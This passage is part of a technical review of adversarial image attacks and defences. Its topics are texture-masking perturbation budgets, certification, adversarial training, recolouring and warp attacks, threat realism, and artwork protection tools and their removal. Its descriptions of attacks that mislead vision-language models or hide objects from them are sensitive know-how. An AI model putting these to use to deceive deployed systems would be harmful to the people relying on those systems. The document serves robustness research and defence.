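κ · ‖m‖₂ = κ · √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m_d²) ≤ R

The left side is the distance from the clean image to a corner of the box, where every value is at its limit. No other point in the box lies further away. Both rules apply to one image at a time, because the map m depends on the image.

A 224×224 photograph, with 150,528 values, might be mostly sky with a small patch of gravel. Its masking budget might allow changes of 2 levels at 99% of the values and 16 levels at the other 1%. An L-infinity guarantee at 4/255 does not cover this budget, because about 1,500 textured values can change by more than 4 levels, even though the guarantee covers changes twice as large as the budget allows everywhere else. The model may still withstand every attack within the budget, but the guarantee does not prove it.

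The L2 rule fails by a wider margin. The corner of this box is about 991 levels from the clean image, or 3.9 on the scale from 0 to 1, while Cohen and colleagues reported their ImageNet certificates at a radius of 0.5. A box on an image of this size fits inside that radius only if its root-mean-square limit is no more than a third of a grey level. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same radius allows a limit of 2.3 levels. An L2 certificate is therefore little use for covering a masking box on a full-sized photograph, with or without strong texture.

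### Training on the sigma-map

Croce and Hein tested how much norm-ball training helps against attacks limited by their sigma-map. They trained small networks in five ways: without attacks, with L-infinity attacks, with L2 attacks, with sparse attacks that can give a few pixels any colour, and with sigma-PGD. They ran both sigma-map attacks on 500 test images, allowing changes to up to 50 pixels on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

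| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, sigma-PGD | MNIST, sigma-CornerSearch | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, sigma-PGD | CIFAR-10, sigma-CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2 | 49.2 | 80.4 | 88.4 | 27.6 | 52.4 |
| L-infinity | 98.5 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 79.9 | 50.4 | 63.6 |
| L2 | 99.0 | 80.2 | 89.2 | 80.4 | 53.2 | 66.0 |
| Sparse | 96.4 | 57.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 34.6 | 58.2 |
| Sigma-PGD | 99.3 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 76.2 | 62.8 | 67.6 |

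The results support the claim that norm-ball training already helps against sigma attacks. Under sigma-PGD on CIFAR-10, L-infinity training gave about two-thirds of the gain from sigma-specific training, and L2 training gave nearly three-quarters. Under sigma-CornerSearch, the L2-trained network scored 1.6 points below the sigma-trained one, which is within the sampling error for 500 images. Its clean accuracy was also four points higher.

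The pixel limit probably explains much of this. In an earlier example, a colour pixel could change by 12, 8 and 4 levels in its three channels. Changing 100 such pixels by their full limits gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.59, not far outside the usual CIFAR-10 ball of radius 0.5. Changing all 1,024 pixels this much would give an L2 size of 1.88. Norm-ball training may therefore help much less against the full masking box, which Croce and Hein did not test. They also do not state their norm-ball training radii for CIFAR-10, and a different radius might narrow or widen the gap.

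Sigma-specific training gave little protection outside its budget. When an attacker could change ten pixels to any colour, the sigma-trained CIFAR-10 network had 5.6% accuracy under CornerSearch, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary network and 13.8% for the L2-trained one. A defender unsure which kind of sparse attack to expect would do better with L2 training, at least on these small networks.

### Unequal limits on data other than photographs

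*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* gives a general method for adversarial training with unequal limits. It replaces the norm ball with

‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where the matrix Ω rescales the perturbation before the norm measures it. A diagonal Ω with entries 1/mᵢ and p = ∞ gives the masking box, with ε in place of κ. Off-diagonal entries make the limit on one feature depend on the changes to others.

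The experiments involved malware, credit applications and Twitter spam, not photographs. One version gives wider limits to features that matter more to the prediction. Another derives Ω from the covariance of the training data, so features that normally rise and fall together can change further together within the limit. Against an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in malicious PDF files, an ordinary detector succeeded 11.1% of the time. Adversarial training raised this to 87.4% with equal limits and to 92.9% with covariance-based limits, which also gave slightly better accuracy on clean files.

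Setting different perturbation limits for different inputs may help less with photographs than with spam detection, because pixel values all share one scale. A spam detector's inputs include follower counts and ratios, whose scales differ so much that equal limits make little sense.

The method's projection step also needs changing for a masking box. When a perturbation exceeds the budget, the method shrinks all of it by the same factor. In a box, a single pixel at twice its limit would then halve the changes everywhere else, which weakens the attack and so the training. Clipping each pixel to its own limit avoids this. The problem is less severe with the L2 budgets used in the experiments.

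The same work adapts two certification methods to unequal limits. One of them uses linear programming to find a lower bound on the margin between the true class and another class. Part of this bound is a penalty for what the attacker can do, which for a masking box becomes

κ Σ mᵢ|νᵢ|

Here νᵢ measures how strongly the bound depends on input i. The expression has the same form as κ Σ mᵢ|gᵢ|, the most an attacker can raise the loss with small changes within the box. A network is therefore hard to certify if it depends heavily on the inputs that the budget lets an attacker change most.

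For a network trained with equal limits, the method certified 34.7% of 1,000 spam accounts when the certificate used equal limits and 80.2% when it used covariance-based limits. Both certificates used ε = 0.3, but their sets of allowed perturbations differ in shape and size, so the higher figure may only mean that the second set was easier. Comparing two networks on the same set is more informative. Covariance-based training raised the certified share by eight points under equal limits but by only one point under covariance-based limits.

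### Certified ellipsoids for photographs

*ANCER* certifies unequal limits on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. It extends randomized smoothing by giving the noise at each pixel value its own standard deviation σᵢ. Let p_A be the smoothed classifier's score for its top class and p_B its score for the runner-up. The prediction stays the same for every perturbation with

√( Σ δᵢ²/σᵢ² ) ≤ ½ [ z(p_A) − z(p_B) ]

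where z is the function that converts proportions to positions on the bell curve. If the scores are 90% and 10%, the right side is 1.28, so an attacker who changes one value alone can move it by up to 1.28 times its noise level without changing the prediction.

Setting each noise level σᵢ proportional to mᵢ would give the certified region exactly the shape of the weighted L2 masking budget. *ANCER* instead chooses the noise levels for each test image to maximise the volume of the certified region, which could extend furthest either over the sky or over the gravel.

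Even noise shaped by a masking map could not realistically certify the full box. At a corner of the box, every pixel changes by its full limit, so the corner is √d times as far from the original image in these units as a full-limit change to one pixel. For a 224×224 image and the scores above, the noise at each value would need a standard deviation about 300 times that value's limit. If the limit is one level, this standard deviation exceeds the whole range from black to white.

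*ANCER* also covers weighted sums such as the one Luo and colleagues use. With uniform noise between −λᵢ and λᵢ, the prediction is constant for

Σ |δᵢ|/λᵢ ≤ p_A − p_B

The right side can't exceed 1, so Luo and colleagues' budget of 70 on CIFAR-10 would require λᵢ to be at least 70 times the local standard deviation (SD). At a pixel with an SD of 0.1, the noise would range from −7 to 7 on a scale where white is 1. The method can certify a region of the right shape, but only for budgets far smaller than the ones attackers use.

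Certificates of different shapes are also hard to compare. Under one *ANCER* criterion, an ellipsoid is better than a ball only if it contains the ball, so the comparison depends on the ellipsoid's shortest axis. The other criterion compares volumes, which depend on the geometric mean of all the axes. If half the noise levels are 1 and half are 4, the geometric mean of the axes is twice the shortest axis. A defender cannot determine from either number whether the certified region contains the masking budget.

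A masking certificate must also account for a budget that depends on the clean image when the classifier receives only the altered one. If the classifier computed its noise levels from the image it received, the clean and altered images would go through two different smoothed classifiers, and the inequality would not connect their predictions. *ANCER* handles this dependence on the input with a memory-based procedure, which it acknowledges is resource-intensive.

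### Leaving important pixels unchanged in training

Redgrave and Czajka, who ran the 330-person visibility study, developed a training method that also sets a separate limit for each pixel. Their salient-information training bases the limits on importance instead of texture. A map M marks the pixels that matter most for recognising the object, and the training attack leaves those pixels alone:

δ′ᵢ = δᵢ(1 − Mᵢ), with Mᵢ equal to 0 or 1

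The idea is that adversarial training makes a network discard fine details that are useful on clean images, and that protecting important pixels during training should let it keep some of those details. The maps of important pixels come either from human outlines of the object or from another adversarially trained network. In the second case, the method marks the smallest set of values that accounts for half of that network's total gradient.

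At test time, attackers could change every pixel. The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracies (in percent) for the method, standard adversarial training and pixel-reweighted training (PART), which does roughly the opposite of the method by lowering the limit at unimportant pixels.

| Network | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 74.4 | 68.3 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
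| ResNet-18 | PART | 80.0 | 75.3 | 58.8 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Salient-information | 82.3 | 77.7 | 60.2 | 35.1 |
| WideResNet-34 | Standard adversarial | 83.9 | 80.1 | 66.3 | 45.5 |
| WideResNet-34 | PART | 78.5 | 73.9 | 57.2 | 33.8 |
| WideResNet-34 | Salient-information | 86.1 | 81.3 | 63.0 | 36.5 |

On the larger network, salient-information training raised clean accuracy by two points but lowered accuracy against attacks at 8/255 by nine. Training that leaves some pixels unperturbed evidently gives less protection when a strong attacker can change them. A network trained only on a masking box would have a similar weakness in smooth areas, but this would matter only if attackers were willing to leave visible changes there.

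On ResNet-18, two nearly opposite maps produced almost the same robust accuracy at 8/255, so the improvement may come from weakening the training attack, and the choice of pixels may matter little. Similarly, on bird photographs, salient-information training with human-drawn outlines raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 34.6% to 52.3% and its accuracy at 1/255 from 27.8% to 42.7%. But "friendly" adversarial training, which uses the mildest perturbations that still fool the network and needs no map, reached 53.2% and 44.0%. Comparing the maps with randomly placed masks of the same size would show whether the choice of pixels matters.

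### Robust networks and fine texture

Norm-ball training may also weaken texture attacks indirectly, by making networks depend less on texture. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary ImageNet networks with versions trained on single-step L-infinity attacks of about 1.3 levels, plotting which pixels most affected each network's output. Both versions of ResNet-50 responded to the outlines of objects, but only the ordinary one responded to details such as a dog's hair or the pattern on an insect's wing.

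Plots of this kind can mislead, so the researchers also altered the test images. A median filter removes fine texture but mostly keeps strong edges. After repeated filtering, the adversarially trained networks became more accurate than the ordinary ones, although they started out less accurate. Gaussian blur, which softens both texture and outlines, did not reverse the ranking. Replacing the images' texture with the style of other images gave a similar result to the median filter. The ordinary ResNet-50 then classified 6.9% correctly and the adversarially trained one 11.1%, compared with 75.8% and 71.5% on normal images.

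The adversarially trained network still failed on almost nine in ten restyled images, so it still used texture. But if its output depends less on fine detail, |gᵢ| should be smaller where mᵢ is large, and each level of change hidden in texture should help the attacker less. That fits the lower success rate of smoothed PGD against an adversarially trained network. Itazuri and colleagues tested no attacks limited to textured areas, so this link is an inference.

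### Testing a defence under a masking budget

A defence can look strong under a masking budget because the attack's step size doesn't suit the budget. Suppose an attack moves every pixel by 2 levels per step. A pixel in a smooth region with a limit of 1 level reaches that limit in one step, but a pixel in a textured region with a limit of 40 needs 20 steps. A ten-step attack can therefore use at most half of the budget in the textured region, where the budget is largest. If each step is a quarter of the pixel's own limit, every pixel can reach its limit in four steps.

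Running an L-infinity attack on the rescaled change zᵢ introduced earlier gives the right step sizes, starting points and projection. The evaluator has to clip the final pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, but not z, which must be able to be negative. The map must be computed from the clean image and stay fixed during the attack.

Gradient-free attacks also need adapting. An attack that changes randomly placed squares will waste many queries on smooth areas, where the budget allows almost no change. Choosing squares according to the budget map would make better use of the same number of queries.

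Evaluators also have to check for gradient masking. Redgrave and Czajka used AutoAttack partly because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. In Croce and Hein's experiments, when attackers could set 15 pixels of an MNIST image to any grey level, a gradient-based attack left the L-infinity-trained network with 60.0% accuracy. CornerSearch, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

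This network scored 88.2% under sigma-PGD and 90.0% under sigma-CornerSearch. Under the sigma-map, the gradient-based sigma-PGD was stronger than the gradient-free sigma-CornerSearch on all ten networks, so the usual warning sign of gradient masking is absent. However, sigma-CornerSearch samples randomly and may be too weak to reveal the problem. The 88.2% should count as an upper bound on robust accuracy until someone tries a stronger gradient-free attack.

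Raising κ is another way to check the attack. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and with a large enough κ it should fall close to zero on textured images, unless the map gives most pixels a limit of zero. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is probably failing. Reporting accuracy separately for smooth and textured photographs also helps, since smooth ones can make a defence look better than it is.

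### Recolouring the whole picture

People overlook some changes for reasons unrelated to masking. Making every pixel of a clear blue sky greener by the same small amount adds no grain or edges, so a viewer without the original has little reason to notice. A masking map, however, allows almost no change in such a sky.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into an attack called ReColorAdv. It applies one function f to the colour of every pixel:

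x′ᵢ = f(xᵢ) for every i

Two pixels that start with the same colour therefore end with the same colour. The attack stores f as a grid of points in colour space, adjusts the points by gradient descent, and interpolates between them. It limits how far any colour can move and adds a penalty that encourages similar colours to move in similar ways. In the red, green and blue version, each channel can change by up to 0.1, or about 25 levels, three times the usual L-infinity limit. Another version uses CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal visible differences, and this made the attack stronger and less noticeable in the paper's examples.

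They also combined recolouring with L-infinity noise of up to 8/255 and with small warps. The table uses the CIELUV version and gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network in percent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Clean | Recolouring | Noise | Recolouring and noise | Recolouring, warp and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
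| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

Norm-ball training helped against recolouring, slightly more than training on recolouring did, but it failed when attackers combined recolouring with norm-bounded changes. Training on all three kinds of change together raised accuracy under the full combination to only 3.6%. Converting images to greyscale before classification did not help either, because the attack can still change how light or dark each colour is. An ordinary greyscale network had 4.1% accuracy under recolouring.

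Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining two kinds of change can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose an attacker can darken the whole picture by up to 10% and also change each pixel by up to 0.03. The attacker darkens everything by 10%, then raises one pixel by 0.03. Any other pixel that started at 0.5 has dropped by 0.05, which exceeds the 0.03 limit, so per-pixel changes alone could not produce this image. Darkening alone could not produce it either, because the raised pixel no longer matches the 10% darkening of the rest.

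They describe the recoloured images as almost indistinguishable from the originals but measured the difference only with LPIPS, not with observers. A side-by-side comparison would probably reveal many colour shifts that a single-image test would miss.

### Small warps, alone and with noise

A warp moves parts of the picture instead of changing their colours. In a flow attack, every pixel of the altered image takes its value from a slightly shifted position in the original, with interpolation when that position falls between pixels. Shifting an edge by half a pixel is hard to see, but if neighbouring pixels differ by 200 levels, it changes the values along the edge by up to 100.

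Unlike recolouring, warps have little effect on smooth areas. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, show that a shift of at most s pixels in each direction, with s no more than 1, changes a pixel's value by at most 2sC, where C is the largest difference between that pixel and its eight neighbours. In a sky where neighbours differ by one level, a half-pixel warp changes a value by at most one level. Warps exceed a masking budget mainly at strong edges. For example, the sigma-map allows no change on a straight vertical edge, but a tiny sideways warp changes every pixel along it.

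Noise and warps therefore complement each other. Suppose the noise limit is 8 levels and the warp limit is half a pixel. Noise can change a pixel more than a warp can if the pixel differs from all its neighbours by less than 8 levels, while a warp can change it more if it differs from a horizontal or vertical neighbour by more than 16. If an image has both kinds of pixel, some altered versions of it can be made only by using noise in one place and a warp in another. Jordan and colleagues found both kinds in all 384 CIFAR-10 images they checked.

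Combining noise with warps made a much stronger attack than either alone. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise of 8/255 scored 38.1% against that noise, 14.0% against warps of up to 1.6 pixels and 5.4% against both together. Training on the combination raised the 5.4% only to 9.7%.

Adding a small warp to a noise attack made it stronger but slightly reduced the measured distortion, although a stronger attack would normally be expected to distort the image more. Against the network trained on both noise and warps, noise of 8/255 alone left 36.1% accuracy. When Jordan and colleagues also allowed a warp of up to 0.4 pixels, accuracy fell to 22.8%, and the average LPIPS distance and average loss of structural similarity both decreased slightly. The warp seems to reduce the amount of visible noise the attack needs. Both computed distances have weaknesses as measures of visibility, so observers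 would have to confirm the improvement.

An attacker could combine a warp, a colour shift and noise limited by a masking map. To evaluate such an attack, researchers would have to apply the same warp to the map, because warping the image can move a texture away from the pixels that had high limits. Training or testing on the masking box alone leaves out such combinations.

### Changes inside the budget that alter the label

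A perturbation within the masking budget can still change what the picture shows. The true label has then changed, and a classifier that changes its answer may be right, so the perturbed image is not an adversarial example.

Masking-based budgets can permit an attack that changes an image's correct class, because they allow the largest changes in textured regions and texture sometimes determines the class. Two bird species can differ mainly in their feather markings, and two fabrics only in their weave. The greyscale sigma-map allows an attacker to flatten a fine checkerboard to plain grey, which changes the correct answer if the task is to tell checked cloth from plain cloth.

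Handwritten digits raise the same problem. A black pixel in a one-pixel gap, with white pixels on both sides in its row and its column, has a standard deviation of 0.47 in both directions. Its sigma-map value is therefore 0.69, and with κ = 0.8 the attacker can change it by up to 0.55, which is more than halfway from black to white. Filling such gaps could close the top of an open 4 and make it look like a 9. The limit of 50 changed pixels would not prevent this, because a few pixels are enough.

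Keeping the original label in these cases makes an evaluator count correct answers as failures and underestimate the network's robustness. In training, it teaches the network to ignore markings that distinguish the classes. Norm balls have the same problem, as Sharif and colleagues' label tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed, but lowering ε reduces it everywhere at once. Lowering κ enough to protect the markings on a bird also rules out harmless changes to gravel and foliage.

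Researchers can test whether a masking budget allows changes that alter an image's label by asking people to label images perturbed to the edge of the budget. The test should include perturbations aimed at turning one class into another, since random noise within the budget will rarely alter a marking that distinguishes two classes. If people label the perturbed image differently from the original, the budget is too large for that image, even if nobody notices the change.

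## Whether texture-hidden perturbations are the more realistic threat

A masking-based attack can work in an experiment even if nobody would choose to use it. How realistic it is depends on whether the attacker needs to avoid human notice, whether the perturbation survives on its way to the model, and whether the budget matches the changes such an attacker would make. The answers are different for a road sign than for a painting that an artist wants to keep out of an image generator's training data.

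### Does the attacker need to hide?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original, but found no compelling example.

In most of their cases, the attacker can make obvious changes. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but viewers want to watch the match and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border. Someone who posts intimate pictures of another person only needs that person to stay recognisable. Spammers draw their image advertisements from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

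The examples that papers on defences use to justify small perturbations are also unconvincing, because the attacker has better options. A subtly altered stop sign might fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works from every angle. An invisible pattern on a licence plate might make a traffic camera misread it, but the photograph would then go to a human reviewer, who could still read the plate. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would stop the reviewer from reading it too. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) asks why attackers should have to keep perturbations small when the machine cannot spot large ones. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also says it is unclear how the norm-ball threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

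Gilmer and colleagues tested visible changes on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. Changing only background pixels, by any amount, reduced the network's accuracy to 0% while leaving the digits legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. The sigma-map would rule out most of these changes because its limit on a plain black background is zero.

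An attacker can also submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and adversarial training usually makes it easier by lowering clean accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, ImageNet defences lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy on average and kept 46.7% accuracy under attack, where an ordinary network keeps almost none. If all errors are equally harmful, such a defence is worthwhile only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. That threshold is lower if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

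Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in the text with part of this argument. He holds that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. This is a good reply when attackers are penalized for failed attempts. If a platform bans users after one forbidden upload and its detector misses 5% of such images, an attacker relying on luck would need 20 uploads on average, while a computed perturbation might work the first time. But this only shows that the attacker would want a reliable perturbation, which could be visible or hidden.

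The argument for hiding a perturbation is that a less noticeable attack gives the attacker better deniability and may work for longer before someone catches it. Gilmer and colleagues concede this, but they treat hiding as an advantage rather than a requirement, since an attacker who cannot find a hidden perturbation may still succeed with a visible one.

Evidence about real attackers is thin and comes mostly from outside computer vision. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that a university-industry collaboration by Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for attacks on computer networks. These findings are weaker evidence against hidden attacks than against obvious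 ones, because a successful hidden attack may go unnoticed.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have since created a setting where hiding the change plausibly matters. M-Attack-V2, described earlier, shows that altered pictures can mislead commercial models. An attacker could post such a picture online and wait for someone else to give it to a model, so the picture must not make that person suspicious. It still only has to look normal, because the person has never seen the original.

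### Inspectors with and without the original

Gilmer and colleagues separate indistinguishable perturbations, which must leave the image looking the same as the original when the two are compared, from non-suspicious inputs, which only have to look real. A moderator looking at a stranger's upload has no original to compare it with, unlike an artist checking a protected copy of her own painting.

Most masking thresholds come from experiments in which observers could compare two versions, so they fit the artist but are probably too low for the moderator. If an attacker added a few pebbles to a gravel path or a few leaves to a tree, the moderator would have no reason to object, although both changes are far above threshold. Even the single-image thresholds of Sebastian and colleagues may be too low, because their observers knew which pattern to look for.

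To model what gets past a moderator, a masking budget should raise its limits only in texture. Raising κ everywhere would allow grain in a clear sky, which would still look wrong. The moderator's time and motivation also matter. Someone with two seconds per picture will miss changes that a suspicious colleague would find in a minute.

An attacker who only has to avoid suspicion can often choose which photograph to upload, and can pick one full of foliage, where a masking budget allows large changes almost everywhere. Standard evaluations instead give the attacker a random test image, which may be mostly sky. Success rates averaged over a test set may therefore understate this threat, which is another reason to report results for textured photographs separately.

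### Are sparse, hidden changes more realistic?

Croce and Hein argue that L-infinity attacks are unrealistic because they have to change every pixel, whereas sparse changes hidden by the sigma-map could happen in practice. They offer this as an opinion, and their argument is weak in the settings where an attacker might use such changes.

The number of changed pixels hardly matters for a digital upload, because software can rewrite all 150,528 values of a photograph as easily as a hundred. An L-infinity limit also doesn't force an attacker to change every value, since the L1 attacks of Shirian and colleagues kept most of their success under a limit of 4 levels.

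Printed objects are a worse fit for the sigma-map, because printers and cameras blend the neighbouring pixels that the map compares. If a camera averages each block of four printed pixels into one, changing a single pixel by 12 levels shifts the recorded value by only 3, while brightening a whole patch by 12 levels shifts it by the full 12. Croce and Hein's physical examples, a sticker on a refrigerator and dirt on a windscreen, are visible marks that illustrate the sparse attack without the sigma-map.

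Camera faults do not favour sparse, hidden changes either. Sensor noise alters nearly every pixel slightly, more like an L-infinity perturbation, and a dead pixel usually stands out. These faults are also random, so they rarely push an image in the direction that fools a classifier. An attacker who can edit the camera's output before it reaches the model has the same freedom as one who uploads a digital image.

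The sigma-map's real advantage is that people are less likely to notice the changes, which is a reason to use it without the pixel limit.

### Compression, resizing and denoising

Websites often compress and shrink pictures before a model processes them. JPEG compression divides each DCT coefficient by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number, using larger steps for most of the finer patterns. Suppose the step for one pattern is 40, and an attacker adds that pattern, at a root-mean-square size of 2 levels, to an 8×8 block. This changes the coefficient by 16 before rounding.

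- In a smooth block, the clean coefficient is 0. The altered one is 16, and 16/40 rounds to 0, so compression removes the perturbation completely.
- In a textured block with a clean coefficient of 50, the clean value rounds to one step and the altered value of 66 to two. The change grows from 16 to 40.
- In a textured block with a clean coefficient of 30, both 30 and 46 round to one step, and the change disappears.

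If the coefficients in textured blocks are spread evenly between steps, a change of 16 crosses a rounding boundary 40% of the time and becomes 40 when it does, so its average size is still 16. Texture should therefore help a perturbation survive JPEG as well as hide it, provided the compression does not flatten the texture.

Resizing is less favourable to texture-hidden perturbations. Halving an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels cancels any pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, wherever it lies in the image. Broader patterns survive, but hiding them requires broader texture. An attacker who knows how the website resizes pictures can include that step when computing the gradient.

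A simple denoising filter works best where the image is smooth. Legge and Foley showed with gratings that a texture best hides patterns of a similar scale, so a filter that removes the hidden pattern will tend to blur the texture too. Denoisers trained on many examples can do better because they learn what natural texture looks like.

Luo and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this reasoning but do not isolate the effect of masking. On CIFAR-10, 76% of their masking-based adversarial images were still classified as the target class after JPEG compression, compared with 52.3% for an iterated sign attack. The masking-based images also did best after blurring and changes in contrast and brightness. As with their noise tests, these rates cover only attacks that had worked before the transformation.

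Widening the probability gap, as their attack tries to do, also helps by itself to preserve an altered image's label after compression. In their example, two altered copies of one image were both classified as a ship with probability 0.6. After compression, the copy with the wider gap was still classified as a ship, with probability 0.5, while the other was classified as a dog.

The way they matched the budgets probably matters even more. Both attacks had the same limit under Luo and colleagues' distance. In the earlier example, that limit allowed changes of 18 levels at 100 values. An attack that spreads the same budget over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change each by only about 0.6 of a level. Large local changes survive compression better, so the result may come from concentrating the changes rather than from placing them in texture. A fairer test would compare how well equally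 large perturbations survive compression in textured and smooth areas.

*Adversarial Examples* notes that some adversarial images still work after a camera captures them, and Luo and colleagues cite the same finding from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016). These findings are about adversarial images in general, so they don't show whether masking helps.

### Protecting one's own pictures

People who perturb their own photographs or artwork have a better reason to hide the changes than most attackers do. They want the picture to look good to friends or customers but to mislead software that analyses or learns from it. They can also compare the result with the original, so side-by-side thresholds apply to them.

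*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes several such tools. Glaze shifts a painting's features inside a network towards another artist's style, so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade shifts the features of one subject, such as a dog, towards those of another, such as a cat, to corrupt what the generator learns about the word "dog". Mist disrupts the step-by-step denoising that these generators use to make pictures, but leaves more visible marks than Glaze. All three target future training rather than a finished classifier, so their outputs are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, but visible changes are a problem for them too.

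*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) protects a single object in an image by perturbing the image so that a vision-language model cannot find the object but can still describe the rest. Such models divide an image into patches and use attention weights to set how much each patch influences the others. The attack lowers the weights on the patches that show the object and reduces the information those patches pass on. It needs access to the model's image encoder.

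They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by asking each model whether the object was present. They also compared two L-infinity limits with no limit.

| Model | Limit on each value | Objects still detected | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | 20 levels | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 51 levels | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5 | None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
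| Instruct-BLIP | 20 levels | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 51 levels | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| Instruct-BLIP | None | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

Images looked better with no limit than with a limit of 51 levels, and on BLIP2-T5 removing the limit also hid more objects. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues noticed that the perturbations were most visible in flat areas, and concluded that suitable budgets depend on the image region.

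This conclusion fits the masking research, but the experiment did not test it because none of the attacks used a texture-based limit. The attack with no limit was also free to produce any image allowed under the 51-level limit, so the 51-level attack's worse scores must come from how it searched.

Le, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples for Location Privacy Protection*, reached nearly the opposite recommendation. They wanted to stop software from identifying where a photograph was taken. They used an edge detector to separate each picture's textured and untextured areas, then perturbed one or the other at the same strength setting of about 8 levels. A photograph counted as protected if the right answer was not among the classifier's top five.

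Perturbing untextured areas protected about 80% of photographs, compared with less than 60% for textured areas. The textured areas were smaller, which probably explains much of the difference. The perturbations were also equally strong in both areas, so the comparison doesn't measure the main benefit of masking, which is that texture can hide larger changes.

Le and colleagues argue that changes in the sky attract less attention because people look at the landmark. That may be true of a friend glancing at a holiday photograph, but masking concerns what people can see when they do look, and grain is then easier to spot in the sky than on the landmark. Le and colleagues measured image quality with SSIM and did not test viewers, so their results do not show whether attention or masking matters more.

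The protection also transferred poorly. Against a network that they had not used to compute the perturbation, the two main versions protected only 18% and 20% of photographs, compared with 2.6% for random noise. They left compression to future work. Someone posting to a social network faces both problems, since the recogniser is unknown and the website may well compress the picture.

### Detecting and removing the protection

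The protection an artist adds to a picture has to keep working for as long as copies circulate. The artist cannot update copies that others have saved, so anyone who wants to train on them can wait for better removal software.

One removal method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise and then runs software that removes noise and restores detail. According to Martin and colleagues, heavily textured artwork tends to hide protective perturbations better than flat-shaded artwork, which is easier to clean. In some settings, people could not reliably tell cleaned pictures from the unprotected originals. The difference between textured and flat-shaded artwork is the best sign so far that texture hides perturbations from software as well as from people. It also means protection is weakest for artists whose work has large plain areas, such as cartoonists, and a masking map would further lower the limits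 on perturbation size for their work.

LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a network to reconstruct a picture's perturbation but not its content. It uses a score computed from the reconstruction to classify the picture as protected or unprotected. For pictures it classifies as protected, it subtracts the reconstruction to get an approximately clean copy. Martin and colleagues report that LightShed accurately reconstructs perturbations from several tools, including Glaze and Nightshade, even after moderate processing. It works because these perturbations are more regular than the pictures they alter.

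Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade concentrate their changes along the frequencies that dominate the picture, and that applying one tool after another made the protection easier to detect. Following the picture's content helps hide changes from people but can give a detector a pattern to learn. A masking map has a similar weakness, because anyone can compute an approximate copy of it from the published picture and look for changes where its limits are high. Randomly varying the perturbation within those limits might make it harder to reconstruct, but would weaken it somewhat.

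### Which budget fits which setting

| Setting | Who checks the picture | Most suitable budget |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading forbidden content | Viewers who only need to recognise it | Any change that preserves the content |
| Sending an altered picture to a moderator or an AI user | Someone without the original | Masking limits, relaxed in texture, plus plausible changes of colour or content |
| Protecting one's own artwork or photographs | The owner, who has the original | Masking limits or a visibility metric, tested after compression and removal attempts |
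| Altering a sign or other physical object | Passers-by, if anyone | Visible patches and changes that survive a camera |
| Comparing training methods | Nobody | A norm ball of fixed size |

Texture-hidden perturbations are the more realistic threat mainly when a person looks at a digital picture before the model's mistake takes effect and can intervene. In other settings, replacing a norm ball with a masking map makes the perturbations harder to see but doesn't make the attack more likely.

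Norm balls remain useful because many researchers can apply the same test. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post on the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, suggests that such attacks became popular because one short equation defines them and they require no domain knowledge. This simplicity is convenient in a benchmark, though it is a weakness in a security model. Masking maps differ in their formulas and constants, so scores from two maps are hard to compare, and a new map could make an old defence look better without any change to the network.

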